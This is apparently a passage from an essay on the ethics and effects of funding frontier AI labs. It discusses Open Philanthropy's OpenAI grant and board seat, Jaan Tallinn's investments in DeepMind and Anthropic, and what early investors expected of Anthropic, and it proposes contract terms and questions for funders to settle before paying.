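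Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, asked what OpenAI was getting from Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant. If the sum wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval of it as a safety project. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A defender of the grant has replied that young organisations routinely give board seats to their main backers and that OpenAI had simply invited Open Philanthropy to join in.

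Critics also objected to the close personal ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosing these ties let outsiders take them into account, but it didn't make the evaluation of the grant independent.

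Whether the grant sped up AI is still in dispute. The same defender, who had reviewed correspondence from 2016, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it, and would most likely have turned to investors a little before 2019 or received more from its other donors. A critic answered with a model in which each $1 million spent on this kind of research has a separate 1% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract large investors. On those numbers, $30 million gives a lab with no other money a 26% chance of such a result, but adds only about 3.5 percentage points for a lab that already has $200 million to spend. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion, so the smaller figure is closer to its situation, if they would have paid when asked.

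There is little public evidence of what the board seat achieved. People close to Open Philanthropy say that Karnofsky made room for safety at board meetings and that some good came of it, but that confidentiality prevents them from giving details. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In November 2023 the board, which by then included the former Open Philanthropy analyst Helen Toner, used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned to the job within days, and Toner lost her seat.

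Open Philanthropy said it would judge the partnership partly by whether it concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. The grant probably did less to speed up AI than its harshest critics think, but a funder who pays mainly for influence should be able to show that it had some.

### Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has worried since 2009 that AI could cause human extinction, and he has invested in two of the companies most likely to build the systems he fears. His fund invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company, which Google bought in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025).

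Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). In an interview with the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu, he added that he invested to have a voice, and that he was always a small investor because he tried not to speed the companies up. "Small investor" describes his role at DeepMind better than at Anthropic, where he led a round worth about a fifth of the company's valuation. Although he liked the idea of a company focused on safety, he had doubts about Anthropic from the start and thought, "this is proliferation".

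By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". An institute he co-founded had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded had signed it. Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was by far the most safety-conscious lab, and noted that it could have released its chatbot far sooner. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be doing such dangerous work.

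His influence has declined as the company has grown. In April 2026 he told Hsu that each stakeholder has less and less say, and that he had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. He had refused a board seat because he thought it would conflict with his work for safety organisations. He said he did not think he could make any of the companies do something it didn't want to do.

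Tallinn's best defence is that his money was easy to replace. He says that well-known founders have no trouble raising funds, and that ordinary venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic if he hadn't. He concedes that sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit its first staff. But if venture capitalists would have funded it anyway, the founders didn't need to listen to him, so his influence depended on their goodwill. Investors who rely on goodwill should expect it to count for less once the company has thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars.

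Wei Dai, a computer scientist with similar worries, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn takes the concern about signaling approval seriously. But he has said that when he imagines a world in which he declined to invest, it isn't obviously better, though the difference may still appear.

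### What Anthropic's early investors expected

Some early backers of Anthropic believed it had promised something more specific than to be careful. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, invested in the first round. Critics of Anthropic report that he left talks with Dario Amodei thinking the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. They report the same of Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later bought $500 million of non-voting shares. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones.

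In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and later releases have routinely done the same. Several employees have said that Anthropic never explicitly committed to not advancing the frontier, and only described its priorities at the time. Critics reply that a misunderstanding shared by several important backers is still serious, because the company raised money while it lasted.

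The public record doesn't settle who is right. In early statements, Anthropic talked about avoiding a race and staying reasonably close to the state of the art, but this fell short of a promise. It may have changed its mind as competition grew, in which case it could have told the investors so. Whatever the company once intended, its position has since changed a great deal. As TheZvi reads its prospectus, Anthropic makes AI that improves AI the core of its business plan and says it will lose to its rivals without such AI.

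Nobody seems to have written the commitment down, and a sentence in the investment contract would have shown whether there was one.

Shareholders who join now can enforce even less. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) explains that a special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that a separate trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Even together, the public shareholders couldn't outvote the founders. A Los Angeles Times columnist complains that they must trust the founders to do right by humanity, while the prospectus lists existential risk as a danger (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). This arrangement may make it easier for Anthropic to put safety before profit, since shareholders can't stop it, but it also means that buying shares won't give investors a say in what the company does.

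### Paying for safety work out of the profits

Tallinn gives much of his wealth to AI safety, and the more his investments earn, the more he can give. Grants through the fund he is best known for supporting rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says these figures leave out about half of his giving. MacAskill defends taking a well-paid but harmful job and donating the pay, on the grounds that the next applicant would do the job anyway and give less. The same argument can be made for Tallinn's investments if a less generous investor would otherwise take his place.

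The argument works only if others would have supplied almost all of the investor's money anyway. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into Oxbow, which raises $1 billion, and others would have supplied 80% of that $10 million. The investment adds about 2.8 in a million to the risk. On the figures Kosonen uses, giving $10,000 to AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, so offsetting the harm would take about $276 million. A 2% chance of a $500 million payout gives an expected donation of $10 million, which lowers the risk by 0.1 in a million. The donations offset the harm only if others would have supplied more than 99% of the investor's money, or if safety work is about 28 times as effective as Kosonen's figures imply.

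Even this overstates the case for investing, because the same $10 million in an ordinary fund would also have earned something to give away. Only the extra profit counts in Oxbow's favour. And if Oxbow pays out only once it has built a superintelligence, the money meant to make that system safe will arrive after it has been built.

The case for funding such a firm can look very good in hindsight, as it does with Anthropic. By its first day on the stock market, the company was worth about 2,000 times its valuation in Tallinn's round, though share sales after that round diluted his stake. But investors have to decide beforehand, and most of the firms they could fund will never make anyone rich.

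### Hedging against fast progress

Tallinn has another reason, which people in effective altruism call mission hedging. Money for safety is most useful if AI advances quickly, which is also when shares in AI companies should do best. An investor might therefore prefer these shares even if their average return is lower.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of fast progress, and a dollar given to safety does five times as much good if progress is fast as it does if progress is slow. An ordinary fund turns $1 million into $2 million in either case. AI shares turn it into $5 million if progress is fast and $500,000 if it is slow. The AI shares are worth less on average, $1.85 million. But giving away the proceeds would do as much good, on average, as giving $7.85 million when progress is slow, compared with $4.4 million for the ordinary fund.

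The argument is sound, but it is a poor reason to fund a neolab. Oxbow could easily go bankrupt while OpenAI makes rapid progress, so its shares might be worthless just when the donor needs the money. Shares in a chipmaker or a large listed AI company follow the field's progress much more closely, and buying them from another shareholder gives the company no money directly.

The investor also has to be able to sell in time. Tallinn admits that shares in private companies are hard to sell, and that his approach doesn't work well if very powerful AI is close. TheZvi points out that if Anthropic kills everyone, its shares and bonds will be equally worthless. Anyone hedging this way should decide in advance when to sell and start giving.

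### Questions and terms to settle before paying

A funder has the most power before it hands over the money. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three questions that anyone funding frontier AI can ask a lab. Who inside the organisation can stop a training run or a release, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside it checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

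The funders count an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop work that the firm has used or tested. An honest "we have not yet stopped anything" is acceptable, and it is the most likely answer from a young neolab. The founder of an 11-person firm may find this excessive, but it is much easier to give someone the power to stop a training run before the firm has a valuable one under way.

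Funders should ask themselves and one another whether anyone who understands the risks has already refused to fund the firm, and why. They should also ask whether the firm would get the money on the same terms from somebody else and, if so, why they expect the founder to listen to them. An investor who expects the firm to do harm but thinks others would fund it anyway could publish those concerns before investing, so that engineers considering a job there can read them.

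Some protections belong in the contract:

- The firm receives the money in instalments, and the later ones depend on safety tests by an outsider. Investors more often tie instalments to technical progress, which rewards speed. Open Philanthropy planned yearly reviews of its OpenAI grant, but its published plan ties only renewal to the results, not the second and third payments.
- Any promise about staying behind the frontier says how to measure the frontier, who judges, and how much notice the firm must give before changing its policy.
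- The safety commitments bind any company that buys the firm or takes over its staff and technology, and the firm deletes dangerous model weights if it closes.
- A director whom the funder appoints can see safety results, and can tell the funder in general terms what difference the appointment has made.
- The funder may criticise the firm in public and explain a decision to withdraw.
- An investor who justifies the investment by future donations pledges a fixed share of the profits now, and lets someone without shares in the firm choose where the money goes.

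A sought-after founder may refuse these terms and take money from another funder who sets no conditions. The first funder then loses a chance to profit, but learns that the firm was unwilling to be held to its assurances. If no one else is willing to fund the firm, the founder must accept the terms or go without the money, so a refusal matters more.
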